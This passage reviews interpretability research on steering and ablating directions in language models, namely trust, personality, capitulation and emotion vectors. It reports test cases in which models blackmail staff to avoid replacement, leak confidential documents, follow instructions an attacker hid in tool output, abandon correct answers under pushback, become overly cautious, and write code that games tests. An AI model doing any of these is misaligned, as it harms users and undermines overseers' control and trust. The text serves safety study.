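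The researchers trained vectors for the user's message because they wanted evidence that steering can change how the model represents the user before it starts to reply. Vectors applied to the reply might only affect its phrasing. The two sets of vectors had similar effects on behaviour, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the six models. The two sets therefore don't act on a single trust direction that the model uses at every token.

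The vectors depended much less on language. The researchers translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French, and trained new vectors for Qwen 3.5 9B on each version. Vectors for different languages had cosines of 0.56 to 0.64, compared with 0.14 between the same model's user-message and reply vectors in English. The translations share scenarios, and probably ways of hedging, so some of this similarity may come from the content of the conversations rather than a general representation of trust.

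In Qwen 3.5 9B, a penalty that favours a few large steering vectors over many small ones cut the effective number of layers steered from 28.5 to 12.2 for the user-message vectors, with little loss of control. A vector trained for layer 13 alone had the same kind of effect but was weaker.

### What else the trust vectors change

Lasnier and colleagues also steered models that were acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. Lowering trust made all six models less likely to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in text they read, and it also reduced other harmful behaviour. At moderate strength, most models lost little of their ability to do legitimate tasks, but stronger steering made some overly cautious. Raising trust increased harmful behaviour in most models.

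The protection against hidden instructions depended on where the researchers added the vectors. They had trained the vectors only on users' messages, but adding them to tool output made attacks less successful in every model. Adding them only to the user's messages did not help, and in one model it made attacks more successful. The vectors therefore seem to control how much the model relies on whichever text they are added to. This is closer to what one would expect of trust than a general change in the model's mood or competence would be.

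Lowering trust could also work by making the model refuse more or agree less readily. To check this, the researchers compared the trust vectors with refusal and sycophancy (a tendency to go along with the user) directions found by published methods. In three models, the average cosine similarities were below 0.02 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that the concepts are distinct, because the two sets of trust vectors were also nearly at right angles to each other.

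The behavioural comparison is better evidence. Steering along the sycophancy direction changed most scores by less than 5 points, and steering along the refusal direction badly damaged performance on legitimate tasks. Neither reproduced the effects of the trust vectors. But the researchers added the refusal and sycophancy directions at one layer and the trust vectors at every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

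In one type of test scenario, a model learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and finds information it could use for blackmail, although nobody asks it to blackmail anyone. In three versions of this scenario, Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed someone in 76% of unsteered runs. Lowering trust at full strength reduced this to 8% in one version and to zero in the other two. The steered model may have doubted the emails, but a general increase in caution would also reduce blackmail, so this result is hard to attribute to trust alone. Raising trust did not consistently increase blackmail, though it did increase leaking in scenarios where an outsider asked for confidential documents.

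### Directions that detect but don't control

The vectors in TRUSTMI were optimised for control, but a direction optimised for prediction doesn't necessarily control the model's behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explained each answer. The answers gave each character a score on each trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character. Frising and Balcells then prompted the model with each description and ten general questions, and fitted linear regressions from the activations to the trait scores.

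The directions detected traits well. When a prompt described a personality with adjectives, the directions separated adjectives typical of a high score on a trait from those typical of a low score, and they did this best in the middle to late layers. Averaged word vectors might also do this, since the test depends on the meanings of single adjectives.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and told it to choose the five that suited it best. Steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices in steps from mostly introverted to mostly extraverted. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength they tried. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, such as those about a difficult decision, although personality is hard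 to measure in such text.

The result also depended on the tokens used to find the direction. Directions from the last token of the prompt separated the adjectives cleanly but did not steer the model's choices reliably. Directions from the average over the whole prompt steered them best. A researcher who had chosen the last token because it gave good probes would have concluded that personality can't be steered this way.

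Harada and Hamada found an even clearer gap between detection and control. They asked Llama 3 8B which trait each of the 60 items in a Big Five questionnaire measures. They looked in the feed-forward units for single neurons that were more active for one trait's items than for the others, then changed the activity of the 30% most selective neurons for a trait. For instance, to make the model classify an extraversion item as an agreeableness item, they set the agreeableness neurons to unusually high values and the extraversion neurons to unusually low ones.

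An intervention at layer 16 changed a linear probe's label to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. But when the model itself had to name the trait after the same kind of intervention, it almost never gave the intended answer. Changing neurons throughout the model worked better, with success rates of up to about 50%, though the rates varied greatly between traits. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" often produced "extraversion" instead.

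The high success rate with the probe is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Feed-forward neurons write directly into the residual stream, and the researchers chose neurons whose activity distinguishes the traits, so forcing these neurons to extreme values is almost certain to move a probe on that stream. The model's answer may not change, because its many other layers and heads can work from the original text. Researchers should judge an intervention by its effect on what the model writes rather than on another probe.

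### Removing a direction for giving in

Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model depends on it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) applied directional ablation to models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They asked eight Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models factual questions, then objected in one of four ways, such as doubting the answer or claiming that an expert disagreed. They wrote five versions of each objection so the results would not depend on a single wording.

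A "flip" is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions on which a model flipped after some objections and kept its correct answer after others. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Using the same questions for both cases prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. They measured the direction's AUC on questions left out of the calculation. Before collecting any data, they set 0.70 as the minimum AUC for a usable direction. They also required the AUC to exceed a threshold based on shuffled labels.

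They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models and counted flips on new questions:

| Model | AUC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUC had a detectable effect. Removing it eliminated about a quarter of the flips without making the model noticeably more likely to avoid answering. The direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B had also beaten its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have counted it as a discovery. But a direction can carry significant information about the label without the model using that information.

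Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters causally, but three models are too few to establish this. The interval for Qwen 2.5 1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction could matter as much as the one in the 7B model. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction that large. Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers postponed testing it to stay within their budget.

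Aamir and Bin Adil took the unsuccessful removal in Qwen 2.5 1.5B as evidence that their procedure doesn't disturb models in general. Removing an unrelated direction from the 7B model would be a better test, because the same intervention can disrupt one model more than another.

The best trust probe on a Llama head had an accuracy of 66.5%, or an AUC of about 0.73 if the scores are normally distributed. That AUC is between those of the Llama direction that had no effect when removed and the Qwen direction that did. Removing the trust direction could therefore plausibly have an effect or not, though the same cut-off need not apply to a different construct.

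### Steering with emotion vectors

Anthropic's emotion vectors, which come from averaged activations on stories, give consistent results for prediction and control. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. An activity's score correlated .71 with activation along the "blissful" vector while the model read about the activity, and −.74 with activation along the "hostile" vector.

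They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the Elo formula, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with an equally rated rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how strongly it changed them was .85.

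The vectors also affected more consequential behaviour. In a blackmail test similar to the one in TRUSTMI, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering with "desperate" or reducing "nervous" raised this rate, while steering with "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering with "angry" also raised the rate, but at high strength the model revealed the secret to the whole company and could no longer use it for blackmail.

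They found a similar pattern in programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. "Desperate" made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and "calm" made it less likely.

An emotion vector could affect a model's choices directly, or only by making emotional words more likely. The "desperate" vector favours words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and a model that has written a few panicky sentences may continue in the same spirit. When the researchers reduced "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. But when they increased "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as often while its written reasoning seemed composed. A change in vocabulary can't easily explain the cases with composed reasoning, so they are better evidence of a direct effect.

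### What successful steering leaves open

Even when steering works, the vector may represent a different concept from the one in its name. The distrustful replies in TRUSTMI often suggest checking something, so the vectors could partly represent general caution. To separate the two, researchers could run a discriminant test that steers the model on requests that carry a risk but don't depend on the user's word, such as a question about storing bleach safely. Lowering trust in the user should not add warnings to those answers, whereas increasing general caution would.

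A successful vector also need not be the only one that works. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's preference between two answers by about

α(g·v)

where g is a vector that describes how sensitive the preference is to each entry of the activation. If g = (1, 1), then v = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have exactly the same effect, although they are at right angles. Any vector with a positive dot product with g will push the answer the same way. Finding one vector that increases trust therefore doesn't justify calling it "the" trust direction. For the same reason, two research groups could find very different vectors for trust without either having made a mistake.

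Finally, steering may push activations to places they never reach on ordinary text. In the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as the average activation, at several layers at once. The result shows that steering can change what the model does, but the model may not depend on that direction without steering. Ablation, which removes the direction, is a better test of that dependence. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the direction for giving in left about three quarters of the flips, so the model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour.

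Combining patching with a single direction would avoid unnatural values. Instead of copying the whole activation from a source text, the researcher copies only its component along a vector u of length 1:

h ← h + (u·ĥ − u·h)u

In the two-entry example, the swap changes the answer for a distrusted review from "low" to "high" when u = (1, 0) and leaves it at "low" when u = (0, 1). This distinguishes the entry the model uses from the one that only a probe can use. The swap also sets the component to a value that a real text has produced.

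For perceived trustworthiness, researchers could use two versions of one review as the source and target, such as one whose writer has used her drill every weekend and one whose writer hasn't used it yet. If swapping the trust component changed the model's verdict, and an equally large change to the sentiment component did not, the model would be using the direction to judge trustworthiness. The researchers could repeat the swap while the model summarises the review. A model that uses the direction without being asked about trust might present the reviewer's complaint as a fact in one summary and as an allegation in the other.
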